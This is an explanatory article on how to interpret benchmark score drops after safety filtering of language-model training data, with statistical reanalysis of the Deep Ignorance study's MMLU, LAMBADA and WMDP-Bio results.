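# What a drop in benchmark scores measures after training data is cleaned

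## The score gap and the three ways to read it

Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often try to make a model safer by removing toxic or dangerous text from its training data or by training it to refuse harmful requests. The resulting model sometimes scores lower on standard tests than a baseline model, which went through the same training without the safety intervention. The score gap is the baseline model's score minus the other model's score. On a test of a thousand questions, a gap of four percentage points means that the baseline model got forty more right. Whether that is a problem depends on what those questions were about.

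### From raw text to a trained model

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. Most of what a model can recall about chemistry or history comes from this stage, as does its ability to write insults. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better material.

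A pretrained model only continues the text it receives. Fine-tuning, a later training stage that uses far fewer examples, turns it into an assistant. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 and named the result InstructGPT. Hired labellers wrote example answers, which the model learned to imitate. The labellers then ranked several of the model's outputs against each other, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the first model to produce outputs that the second rated highly. The three steps used about 13,000, 33,000 and 31,000 prompts, respectively.

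A pretraining filter is a rule or classifier that decides which documents to remove from the training text. Tice and colleagues wanted to know whether stories about misbehaving AI make models misbehave, so their blocklist targeted talk of AI in general and of sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data. They replaced the flagged documents by sampling again from the rest, so the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount of text. Without this step, nobody could have separated the effect of removing those documents from the effect of training on less text. Resampling did introduce some repetition, and 453.5 billion of the filtered model's 500 billion tokens were unique. Each run took about 20,000 hours on H100 chips, so training a proper baseline model takes a lot of compute.

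### Benchmarks and how to score them

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, its items, together with a rule for marking the answers. Seven benchmarks carry much of the evidence on score gaps:

- MMLU is a general exam of 14,079 four-option test questions in 57 subjects, which Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues published in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020).
- *HellaSwag* (2019), by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, has 70,000 items, about 10,000 of them in the test set, and each offers four possible endings to a short description of an everyday activity.
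- *The LAMBADA dataset* (2016), by Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues, consists of narrative passages whose last word the model has to supply, with no options to choose from.
- *PIQA* (2019) tests physical common sense with about 3,000 test questions, each with two possible solutions of which exactly one is correct, as *POSQA* (2023) summarises the format.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues' *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), has 4,157 four-option questions on knowledge that borders on biological, chemical and cyber weapons (some other work counts 3,668).
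- *TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, has 817 questions in 38 categories, written to tempt a model into repeating a popular misconception, and the model answers in its own words.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions by experts in biology, physics and chemistry, and its hardest subset, Diamond, keeps 198 of them, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026).

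The score is usually the percentage of items the model gets right, but evaluators can determine its answer in several ways. In ordinary multiple choice, the prompt contains the question and the lettered options. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:", compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the most likely letter as its answer. A model needs some familiarity with the exam format to answer this way, so Tice and colleagues mixed a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions into the second part of their training.

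Cloze scoring leaves the options out of the prompt. The evaluator computes the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. HellaSwag suits this method because every ending is a natural continuation of the scene. TruthfulQA has a multiple-choice version that is scored similarly. Lin and colleagues computed the probability of each reference answer separately, then scored the model by the share of the total probability that it assigned to the true answers.

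Long answers are at a disadvantage here, because each additional word multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. Evaluators can correct for this. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) scored some of their tests with log[P(a|q) / P(a)], which measures how much the question q raises the probability of the answer a. When they tried different measures on TruthfulQA, the trends across model sizes stayed about the same, but the absolute scores changed a great deal. A score gap between two models is therefore meaningful only if both were scored the same way.

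When a benchmark uses generated answers, the model writes freely and a person or a program grades the result. Lin and colleagues graded the TruthfulQA answers themselves, scoring truth and informativeness separately. They needed both scores because their definition counts "No comment" as truthful, so a model that gave that reply to all 817 questions would get a perfect score for truth.

Any test with options has a chance level, the score that random guessing would earn: 25% with four options, 50% on PIQA. On LAMBADA it is practically zero. The chance level also shrinks score gaps. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the items and guesses at the rest among m options. Its expected score is

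k + (1 − k)/m.

If a model guesses at random whenever it doesn't know the answer, the largest GPT-3's score of 43.9% on MMLU corresponds to knowing about a quarter of the answers. On the same assumption, a model that loses its knowledge of a tenth of the items drops by 10 points if it has to produce the answers itself, 7.5 points if it chooses from four options, and 5 points if it chooses from two. Real models don't fit this assumption exactly, because they have partial knowledge and can score below chance, as most of the models that Lin and colleagues tested did on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA.

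### The alignment tax

Researchers often call a loss of this kind an alignment tax, or safety tax, meaning the capability, effort or time given up to make a model safer. According to Wiktionary, the term comes from an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Two years later, Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured it in language models. Their only intervention was a long prompt containing fourteen sample conversations with a polite and helpful assistant, so they could compare the same model with and without it. They headed the results "Alignment Taxes/Bonuses" because the prompt slightly lowered scores on LAMBADA but helped their largest models write code.

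Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, give the definition as a formula. With both models on the same fixed set of tests,

alignment tax = score before the safety training − score after it.

This is another name for the score gap, and a negative value means a gain. Filtering takes effect while the model is still being trained, so there is no earlier score to compare against, and the baseline has to be an otherwise identical model trained on the unfiltered text. Sun and colleagues warn that the gap has several sources. Their method addresses safety training that overwrites useful skills, but they add that the way a model learned to refuse, or the sensitivity of the benchmark, can also contribute.

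Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, described three kinds of tax in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022). A performance tax is a loss of performance on some capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Development taxes are the researchers' time, the computing and the pay for human feedback. For InstructGPT, Leike roughly guessed that these came to 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release, which was about nine months for GPT-3 and closer to three by the time of the essay. A benchmark gap can measure only the performance tax, so it could be zero even if a filter took a year to build and doubled the cost of data processing.

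Benchmarks capture only part of the performance tax. Leike points out that standard tests miss how usable a model is, and pretrained models are not very usable. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some reading and translation tests, yet labellers preferred its largest version to the GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. Leike would rather measure the tax in compute. If the aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match the old performance, the tax is 100%. In a competitive market, Leike argues, even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive, because customers can move to a less careful supplier. A developer who sees a score gap therefore has a strong reason to ask whether it is a tax at all.

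### Three readings of a drop

If the gap is larger than chance or a careless comparison would produce, the model may have lost something its users want. Li and colleagues concede this possibility for their own method, which removes hazardous knowledge from a finished model. Attackers and defenders both use knowledge of computer security, so removing it may make the model less useful to both.

The drop may also be intended. Li and colleagues built WMDP so that developers could lower a model's score on it without lowering scores on MMLU and similar tests, so a large gap on WMDP is a success. A drop is also a success on any ordinary exam item that happens to test target knowledge, the knowledge the developer set out to remove, but there it looks like a loss of general ability.

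The drop may also come from a flaw in the test. Some items reward models for picking up on cues unrelated to ability, such as an offensive stereotype in the answer marked correct or a writing style that gives away the wrong options. A model that stops picking up on these cues scores lower without being a worse model.

Anyone arguing for this last reading has to say what the test was supposed to measure, which is a question of validity. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) treats a benchmark score as support for an inference about a stated capability. A test is valid for a claim to the extent that its scores justify the claim, so the same test can be valid for one claim and poor for another. For example, Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but that a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, since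 it may be unable to put the facts together into a working plan.

SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, had a more obvious flaw. It was meant to test common sense about what happens next, and BERT, an early language model from Google, scored 86.7%. Zellers and colleagues then trained and tested BERT on the four endings alone, without the scene they were meant to complete. It still scored 74.8%, compared with 25% for guessing. The machine-written wrong endings had a recognisable style, so SWAG scores were decent evidence that BERT could detect that style and much weaker evidence of common sense.

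### The gap as a sum

People argue over these readings as if one of them had to win. On a mixed test all three can be true together, and a little arithmetic shows how. Sort the items into groups that do not overlap. For each group, let w be its share of the test and d its drop, the baseline model's accuracy on those items minus the other model's. The number of correct answers on the whole test is the sum of the correct answers in the groups, so

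score gap = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + …

Here is an invented test of 1,000 items:

| Items | Share of test | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy after filtering | Drop (points) | Contribution to gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test target knowledge | 5% | 70% | 30% | 40 | 2.0 |
| Reward something unwanted | 15% | 60% | 50% | 10 | 1.5 |
| Test useful ability | 80% | 65% | 64% | 1 | 0.8 |
| Whole test | 100% | 64.5% | 60.2% | 4.3 | 4.3 |

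The filter removed eight useful answers per thousand items, a loss of 0.8 points. Reporting the full 4.3-point drop as lost ability therefore overstates the loss by a factor of about five, and claiming that the filter removed only what it should have ignores the loss altogether. Scores can also rise on some items after filtering, which can hide losses on others. For example, a gain of 5 points on 40% of the items exactly offsets a loss of 20 points on another 10%, so the total gap is zero.

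How much a filter lowers a benchmark's total score depends largely on the share of questions that belong to the target group. Each MMLU subject has at least 100 of the 14,079 test questions. If a filter took a model from a perfect score to pure guessing in one of the smallest subjects, the model would lose about 75 answers, and its overall score would fall by roughly half a point. Losing 75 answers scattered over all 57 subjects would lower the total by the same amount. In WMDP, by contrast, nearly all items belong to the target group, so the total is close to the target group's score.

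The same is true of averages over several benchmarks, where each benchmark is a group. Tice and colleagues report a safety tax of at most 4 percentage points on average over seven benchmarks, for a version of their method that adds stories about well-behaved AI to the training text. If the seven count equally, an average drop of 4 points could mean a drop of 4 points on every benchmark, or 28 on one and none on the rest.

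The formula is true by definition, but items can be sorted into the wrong groups. Two careful people may disagree about whether a question about viral genetics belongs with target knowledge or useful biology. An item can also fit two groups, such as a question on target knowledge whose marked answer is wrong. These items need their own group or a rule fixed in advance, because counting them twice would make the parts add up to more than the gap.

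## Chance, missing controls and other faults of comparison

Breaking down a score gap by question group assumes that the safety intervention caused the gap. But a model may also score lower because it trained on less text, because the replacement documents prepared it poorly for the test, because the evaluators ran the test differently, or by chance. Any of these can produce a gap of a point or two, and the gaps in question are often no larger.

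### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Even when the filtered model and its baseline train from scratch on the same number of tokens, their training data differs by more than the removal, because the developer has to replace the removed text. The developer can repeat some of the remaining text, as Tice and colleagues did, or add other text. The write-up should therefore state how the developer replaced the text.

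Repetition seems to be the smaller problem. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that, with suitable changes to the training recipe, up to ten passes over heavily filtered data can work better than one pass over a collection ten times larger. If a filter removes a tenth of the text, a model needs only about 1.1 passes over the rest to train on the same amount of text.

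Other text is harder to discount. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how well the vocabulary of a training corpus matches that of a benchmark. If Q(w) is the share of the benchmark's words that are the word w, and P(w) is the same share in the training text, their measure is the cross-entropy

−Σ Q(w) log P(w),

which is low when the benchmark's words are common in the training text. They trained 3.36-billion-parameter models on three web corpora, and this number alone ranked the corpora correctly by accuracy on all eight benchmarks they compared. Corpora differ in many ways, so they also varied the selection within a single one, DCLM, a public collection of web pages. They kept the 20, 40, 60 or 80% of documents that best matched seven target benchmarks, and trained a smaller model on 70 billion tokens from each selection. Accuracy on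 the targets rose by about 14 points for each bit of cross-entropy removed, while the average of four other benchmarks showed no such trend. Replacement text can therefore raise or lower a score through its vocabulary, whatever the filter took out.

Kim and colleagues also trained a comparison model on a random sample of the whole corpus with the same token budget, and ran every condition three times with different random seeds. A seed fixes the chance elements of training, such as the model's starting parameters and the order of the documents. For a safety filter, the matching control is a model trained on data from which the same amount of text has been removed at random and replaced by the same rule. The gap between the baseline and this control measures the effect of removing and replacing text of any kind, and any further drop from the control to the filtered model measures the effect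 of removing the particular documents the filter targets.

### The design of Deep Ignorance

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most fully documented public tests of a pretraining filter. Researchers from the non-profit group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford wanted to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a model. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens from the DCLM dataset. A final annealing stage added 50 billion tokens, half web pages and half more specialised text such as academic papers, Wikipedia and worked instructions. Each run of 550 billion tokens took about 15,600 H100-hours, or five days on 128 chips.

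The blocklist has 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on the dangerous topics. The strong filter removes every document that contains two or more of these terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in pretraining and 9.36% in annealing. The weak filter does the same in pretraining, but in annealing it removes a flagged document only if a classifier also marks it for removal, which lowered the share removed to 4.96%.

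The two filters also differ in how the team made up for the lost text. With the strong filter, the team trained for slightly more than one pass over the remaining text to reach 550 billion tokens. With the weak filter, the team replaced the text removed from the annealing data with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. If the weakly filtered model does better on a science exam than the strongly filtered one, it may be because it lost fewer documents or because its replacement text contained more science.

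EleutherAI's team argued in *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the work, that they could make causal claims about filtering because everything except the data was identical. Identical settings rule out many rival explanations, but not chance. The team published one model for each combination of filters, reported no repeat runs, and did not train a model with the same amount of text removed at random.

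These are the scores on the four general benchmarks, in per cent. The last column is the standard error of a difference between two models, calculated from the scores and the number of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 44.92 | 43.21 | 44.82 | 0.59 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.44 | 75.73 | 76.88 | 1.40 |
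| LAMBADA | 5,153 | 47.08 | 47.29 | 54.05 | 0.98 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 55.75 | 55.90 | 55.78 | 0.70 |

The question counts come from the copies of the benchmarks that standard evaluation software loads. Its copy of MMLU is slightly smaller than the published one, and for PIQA and HellaSwag it uses the validation questions because the answers to the test questions are not public. The counts are consistent with the scores. For example, each PIQA percentage corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 1,838.

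On average over the four benchmarks, the strong filter cost 0.52 points and the weak filter gained 1.83. LAMBADA supplies 95% of that gain.

### Error from the choice of questions

A benchmark is a sample of the questions its makers could have asked, and another sample would have given a slightly different score. For a model with accuracy p on n questions, the standard error of the score is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two models, one adds the squares of their standard errors and takes the root. On MMLU this gives

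√(0.4492 × 0.5508/14,042 + 0.4321 × 0.5679/14,042) ≈ 0.0059,

or 0.59 points. If two models were equally good, a difference of more than two standard errors would turn up about one time in twenty.

With the strong filter, the MMLU score fell by 1.71 points, or about 240 questions, which is 2.9 standard errors. The LAMBADA score rose by 6.97 points, or 359 passages, with the weak filter, a difference of 7.1 standard errors. Every other difference in the table is smaller than one standard error. O'Brien and colleagues also tested two more combinations of filters, which makes sixteen comparisons with the baseline in all. If the models were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a better than even chance that at least one of the sixteen differences would exceed two standard errors, so the MMLU result is less striking than it would be alone.

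This calculation treats the two models as if they had sat different exams. They answered the same questions, and models trained on nearly the same text tend to find the same ones hard. It is better to compare them question by question. Let b be the number of questions that only the baseline gets right, and c the number that only the filtered model gets right. Questions that both get right or both get wrong cancel out, so

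score gap = (b − c)/n, with a standard error of about √(b + c)/n.

The standard error can be derived by scoring each question +1 if only the baseline is right, −1 if only the filtered model is right, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these scores. When the gap is small, the variance of the scores is close to the share of questions that only one model gets right, (b + c)/n. Dividing this variance by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the gap.

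The total scores give b − c, about 240 for MMLU, but not b + c, the number of questions that exactly one of the models gets right. If b + c is 20% of the questions, b is about 1,524 and c about 1,284, the standard error is 0.38 points, and the fall is 4.5 standard errors. If it is 40%, the fall is 3.2 standard errors. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, it would be 49%, and the paired formula would give the same standard error as the unpaired one, 0.59 points. The models are public, so anyone can run them and count b and c.

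Pairing removes much of the random variation that comes from which questions are on the test, but none that comes from training, because both formulas treat the two models as fixed. They can show that this filtered model is worse at MMLU than this baseline, but not that filtering caused the difference.

### The strange rise on LAMBADA

By the usual statistical standard, the evidence for a difference on LAMBADA is very strong. But there is no obvious reason why removing virology papers from the training data would make a model better at predicting the last word of a story. Something other than the filter probably caused the difference, and the published scores give some idea of what it was.

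EleutherAI also released the models as they were before annealing, with their scores in EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the description page of the baseline model. At that point the baseline scored 63.03% on LAMBADA and the filtered model 60.82%. (Before annealing, the strong and weak filters are the same.) Annealing then hurt all of them:

| Model | LAMBADA before annealing | After | Change (points) |
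|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.03 | 47.08 | −15.95 |
| Strong filter | 60.82 | 47.29 | −13.53 |
| Weak filter | 60.82 | 54.05 | −6.77 |

The weakly filtered model's score fell less in a stage that lowered every model's score, so the model did not get better at the task. Its replacement text also differed from the strongly filtered model's.

O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the baseline and the weakly filtered model on 98,764 exam-style documents, to check that the models were familiar enough with multiple-choice exams. The documents contained about 36 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the original training data. LAMBADA scores rose sharply, to 61.58% for the baseline and 61.73% for the filtered model, leaving almost no difference between them. It is unlikely that so little exam practice taught either model to follow a story. More likely, annealing had changed how the models continue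 a passage, and the fine-tuning largely reversed that change.

The starting scores in the same experiment should match those in the main table. They nearly do for the weakly filtered model, but the baseline starts at 51.87% on LAMBADA instead of 47.08%, and at 45.70% on MMLU instead of 44.92%. The questions are the same, so they cannot explain the difference. A different saved version of the model or a different scoring set-up could, but the authors give no reason. Both sets of numbers appear again in O'Brien, Casper and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance* (2026), the version they published at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

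Because of this discrepancy, the weak filter's apparent harm depends on which scores are used. With the main table's scores, the filter raises LAMBADA by 6.97 points and lowers MMLU by 0.10. With the other set, it raises LAMBADA by 2.23 and lowers MMLU by 0.96, and after the exam practice the MMLU gap is 1.99.

### How much identical runs differ

Judging a gap between two single runs requires knowing how much scores vary when only the seed changes. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a team that discovered it had been comparing fine-tuning recipes as if a second run of the same recipe would give the same score. When the team repeated a recipe, changing only the seed, the variance between runs was about twice the variance from the choice of questions. The usual error bars cover only the variance from the choice of questions.

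Pretraining is more expensive to repeat, and estimates of how much its results vary by chance differ. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave one of the higher estimates, with accuracy varying by 2–4% for models of 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and warned that benchmark gains of around 2% at this size are often just chance. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) also found unexpectedly high variance across three runs of identical set-ups, in models of 154 million parameters and up. It measured how efficiently the models learn from text in several languages, so its figures cannot be converted into benchmark points.

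Other studies found less variation between runs. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, but a few runs were outliers. Kim and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on five random samples from each of three corpora, and accuracies differed little within a corpus.

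Chance differences between training runs can be larger on a single test than on an average over several. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examined whether a short first round of training on artificial symbol sequences helps a model. Its 3-billion-parameter baseline, trained with three seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 over a set of benchmarks, but the same three runs were spread over 1.6 points on BLiMP, a test of grammar. This first round of training raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points in the three pairs of runs, which is good evidence of a real effect. On BLiMP the measured effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a team with a single pair of runs could have reported either harm or benefit.

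*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports the smallest variation between runs. Its three runs started from the same 1.6-billion-parameter model, already 90% trained, and finished the training with different data. The MMLU scores were 36.1, 36.2 and 36.3, and the average over ten benchmarks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, although one science test varied by 1.3. Because the runs shared 90% of their training, these figures are closer to a lower limit than to the spread between independent runs. The paper cites cost as the reason for using single runs in all its other experiments.

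None of these studies matches the models in Deep Ignorance, but a calculation shows how much depends on the answer. Let s be the standard deviation of a model's true accuracy from one run to the next, and suppose the team trains each version k times. The standard error of the gap is then

√(e² + 2s²/k),

where e is the error from the choice of questions, 0.59 points for MMLU. With one run each and s = 0.1, the strong filter's fall on MMLU is still 2.8 standard errors. With s = 0.5 it is 1.9, and with s = 1 it is 1.1, which would be unremarkable. On LAMBADA, s would have to be about 2.4 points to bring the weak filter's rise down to two standard errors. That is a lot, but the baseline's own score differs by 4.8 points between the two tables.

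Scores from before annealing give a rough idea of the size of s. For one model, the classifier reviewed the flagged pretraining documents, so only some of the documents that the strong filter removes were taken out. According to EleutherAI, this model scored 41.04% on MMLU. The baseline scored 42.80%, and the strongly filtered model, which lost the most text, scored 43.46%. If removing biology lowered MMLU, the strongly filtered model should have scored lowest. The two filtered models differ by 2.42 points, about four times the standard error from the choice of questions, so the cause has to be something in training, whether the seed, the replacement text or both. This difference is also larger than the disputed 1.71-point fall.

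There is also evidence that the fall is real. Two models that had different filters in pretraining but the same strong filter in annealing scored almost the same on MMLU, at 43.21% and 43.16%. A plausible cause is that annealing supplies most of the academic papers in the models' training data, and the strong filter did not replace the science it removed. The blog post also reports slight regressions on MMLU. The strong filter probably did lower scores, but one run of each kind is not enough to show by how much. Every comparison also uses the same baseline. If that run scored high on MMLU by chance, all the filters look worse than they are, so a second baseline would be the most useful addition.

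### Why "no significant drop" does not mean "no drop"

In their main claim, O'Brien and colleagues say only that they observed no degradation of unrelated capabilities. In a figure caption, they make the stronger claim that general capabilities are "unaffected". This stronger claim needs a different kind of evidence, because a test that is too small can fail to detect a loss.

On PIQA, the strong filter lowered the score by 0.71 points, which is half a standard error and far from significant. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of true gaps that fit the data reasonably well, runs from a gain of 2.0 points to a loss of 3.5. A developer who would not accept a three-point loss learns little from this result, because it doesn't rule one out. With fewer questions, the interval would be wider and a significant drop less likely, so a harmful filter would be more likely to pass as harmless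 if the only requirement were that the drop not be significant.

An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the models differ by a meaningful amount, rather than that they are the same. The developer first chooses a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, say one point, and then tests whether the data can rule out a true difference at least that large. In practice, the developer computes the 90% confidence interval for the gap and declares the models equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin. (The level is 90% because the procedure combines two tests, one for too large a loss and one for too large a gain, each with a 5% risk of error.) A developer who worries only about losses can ignore the end of the interval on the gain side.

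For the weak filter on MMLU, the observed gap is 0.10 points, and the 90% interval runs from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 1.1. The filter passes with a margin of two points and narrowly fails with a margin of one. The developer therefore has to fix the margin before seeing the scores, because afterwards it would be tempting to choose one that the filter passes.

PIQA could hardly pass with a one-point margin. Even if the two models scored the same, the interval would extend 2.3 points either way, and narrowing that to one point would take about 9,700 questions. With the paired formula, the existing 1,838 questions would be enough, but only if one model is right and the other wrong on fewer than 7% of them.

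These intervals leave out the differences between runs. On MMLU, with the paired error of 0.38 points from the earlier example and a spread between runs of s = 0.5, a one-point margin would require at least three runs of each model, even if the observed gap were zero. For one filter and its baseline, that is six runs and about 94,000 H100 hours, compared with 31,000 for a single pair.

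## When the benchmark tests the knowledge that was removed

Even if the drop in MMLU score under the strong filter would recur with other seeds, it could be an intended effect of the filter. The filter was meant to remove knowledge of viruses, and virology is one of MMLU's 57 subjects.

Researchers often treat the total MMLU score as a measure of unrelated ability. *ICCU* (2026) tests a method of unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. It uses WMDP to check that the hazardous knowledge is gone and the pooled score on all 57 MMLU subjects to check that other knowledge remains. Virology is one of those subjects, so losing virology knowledge counts as success on WMDP and as damage on MMLU.

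### How much of the MMLU fall biology can explain

Four MMLU subjects are close to what O'Brien and colleagues filtered out: high-school biology (310 questions), college biology (144), virology (166) and medical genetics (100). They contain 720 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or 5.1%. The strong filter lowered the model's MMLU score by 1.71 points, or about 240 correct answers. If all of those were lost in the four subjects, accuracy there would have fallen by 240/720, or 33 points. The same filter lowered the score by only 12.88 points on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, where every question tests knowledge the filter was meant to remove.

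O'Brien and colleagues did score MMLU without the four subjects, and separately on high-school and college biology. They published the results as bars in a chart, without the numbers, so an estimate of biology's share has to rest on assumptions:

| Assumed fall | Answers lost there | Share of the 240 | Answers lost elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology and medical genetics fall as much as WMDP-Bio | 34 | 14% | 206 |
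| All four subjects fall as much as WMDP-Bio | 93 | 39% | 147 |
| All four fall from the MMLU average to pure guessing | 143 | 60% | 97 |

The second row is generous, since much of high-school biology has nothing to do with pathogens. Even so, about 60% of the lost answers must be in the other 53 subjects, where the score falls by 1.1 points. The third row assumes that the model loses all its knowledge of biology, and 40% of the lost answers are still unexplained.

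The weak filter provides a second check on whether lost target knowledge explains the fall on MMLU. It lowered WMDP-Bio by 11.63 points, almost as much as the strong filter did, so it should have caused a similar fall on MMLU if that explanation were right. The weakly filtered model's MMLU score fell by 0.10 points, or 14 correct answers. The model could have lost 84 correct answers in biology and gained 70 elsewhere, perhaps because its replacement text contained more science, but the published scores give no evidence of this.

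How much of the drop is collateral also depends on which of the four subjects count as target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues describe high-school and college biology as benign knowledge that a model should keep, and leave virology and medical genetics out of that group because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. By this definition, losses in high-school and college biology would be collateral, and only the 266 questions in virology and medical genetics test target knowledge. Accuracy on those questions would have to fall by 90 points to explain the whole drop, which is impossible for a model that scores 45% overall.

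The calculation assumes that every question counts equally. If the MMLU score were instead the average of its 57 subject scores, the four subjects would make up 7.0% of the total, and a fall of 24 points in them would be enough. O'Brien and colleagues used the default settings of a common testing program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The program weights group scores by size by default, according to its documentation page, *groups and benchmarks*, and a copy of its MMLU settings on Hugging Face has this weighting switched on. The average is therefore by question, and the required fall is still 33 points.

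The loss is more likely spread thinly over many subjects than concentrated in biology and medicine, and part of it is probably chance. Anatomy, clinical knowledge, college medicine, professional medicine, nutrition and human ageing add 1,374 questions to those in the four biology subjects. If these ten subjects accounted for the entire loss, their scores would have to fall by an average of 11.5 points, nearly as much as the score on WMDP-Bio itself. It is hard to see why removing papers on viruses would lower scores on nutrition questions that much. Scoring the public models subject by subject would show where the loss occurs.

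*LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) reports MMLU losses by subject and shows opposite patterns in two models. The study removed biosecurity knowledge using textbook-style passages written by language models. In one run with a Mistral model, MMLU fell by 1.8 points overall but by 6.2 in biology and 4.6 in medicine. In one run with Llama-3, it fell by 5.7 points overall but by only 0.9 in biology, so most of the damage was far from the target. Even in the Mistral run, a 6.2-point fall in all four biology subjects would explain only 0.3 points of the 1.8-point overall drop.

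*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) removes biology from models trained on Wikipedia, then separately measures how well they predict text about biology, related fields (medicine, chemistry and earth science) and general subjects such as history and geography. Measuring these separately prevents a loss in biology from being mistaken for a loss of general knowledge.

### Answering WMDP-Bio without the questions

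A model can get many WMDP-Bio questions right without the target knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four options gives a score of 46%. Without this shortcut, WMDP-Bio should be easier to interpret than MMLU, because all of it is about target knowledge.

They then gave three language models the options without the questions. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.67%, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%, about twice the chance level. Llama 3.3 is unlikely to have memorised the answers, since its training data ends in December 2023 and WMDP came out the following March. All three models were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, or 31.81%. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20. O'Brien and colleagues classed the 405 as shortcut items, meaning questions that a model can answer from the wording of the options alone, and scored their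 own models on each group:

| Questions | Baseline | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 questions | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut items | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| Other 868 questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

(The strong filter's figures don't quite add up. They correspond to 199 and 301 correct answers in the two groups but 508 in total, so one of them is off by a few questions.)

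All three models did much better on the shortcut items, so the full score overstates how much the filtered models know. A program that always picked the longest option would beat both filtered models, even though their scores of about 40% suggest they know a good deal about the target.

The shortcut items also account for much of the drop. With the weak filter, the model lost 67 correct answers on them and 81 on the rest, so these items, a third of the test, produced 45% of the loss. With the strong filter, it lost 98 on them and 74 on the rest, which raised their share to 57%. Removing knowledge should not stop a model from choosing the longest option, but some cues probably require familiarity with the field. A reader who has seen many virology papers can tell that one option sounds like a real finding and another sounds made up, without knowing the fact being tested.

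A failed experiment supports this explanation. O'Brien and colleagues rewrote the hazardous papers to contain false biology and mixed them into the training data of a filtered model, hoping to confuse the model. Instead, its score on target knowledge often rose. They suspect that the false documents made the model familiar enough with biological language to exploit the wording of the answer options. If so, part of the drop on WMDP-Bio comes from losing that familiarity, which is less useful to an attacker than facts.

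The set of 868 questions still contains cues, because the audit removed only the 405 questions that all three models could guess. Subtracting those 405 from each model's total correct answers shows that the models were right on 34%, 29% and 27% of the 868, still without seeing the questions.

### Why cloze scoring gives a different picture

Cloze scoring leaves the answer options out of the prompt, so the model cannot compare them. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that make no sense without their options, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, and used cloze scoring on the remaining 1,076, with a correction for length. The baseline scored 36.34%, the weakly filtered model 26.77% and the strongly filtered model 24.44%. Random guessing on this many questions gives a score with a standard error of 1.3 points, so neither filtered model is distinguishable from random guessing.

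The filtered models keep about half of the baseline's advantage over guessing in multiple choice, even without the shortcut items, but almost none under cloze scoring. One reason is that multiple choice lets a model eliminate wrong options. A model that knows enough to rule out two of the four options will be right half the time without knowing the answer. Cloze scoring gives no direct credit for eliminating options.

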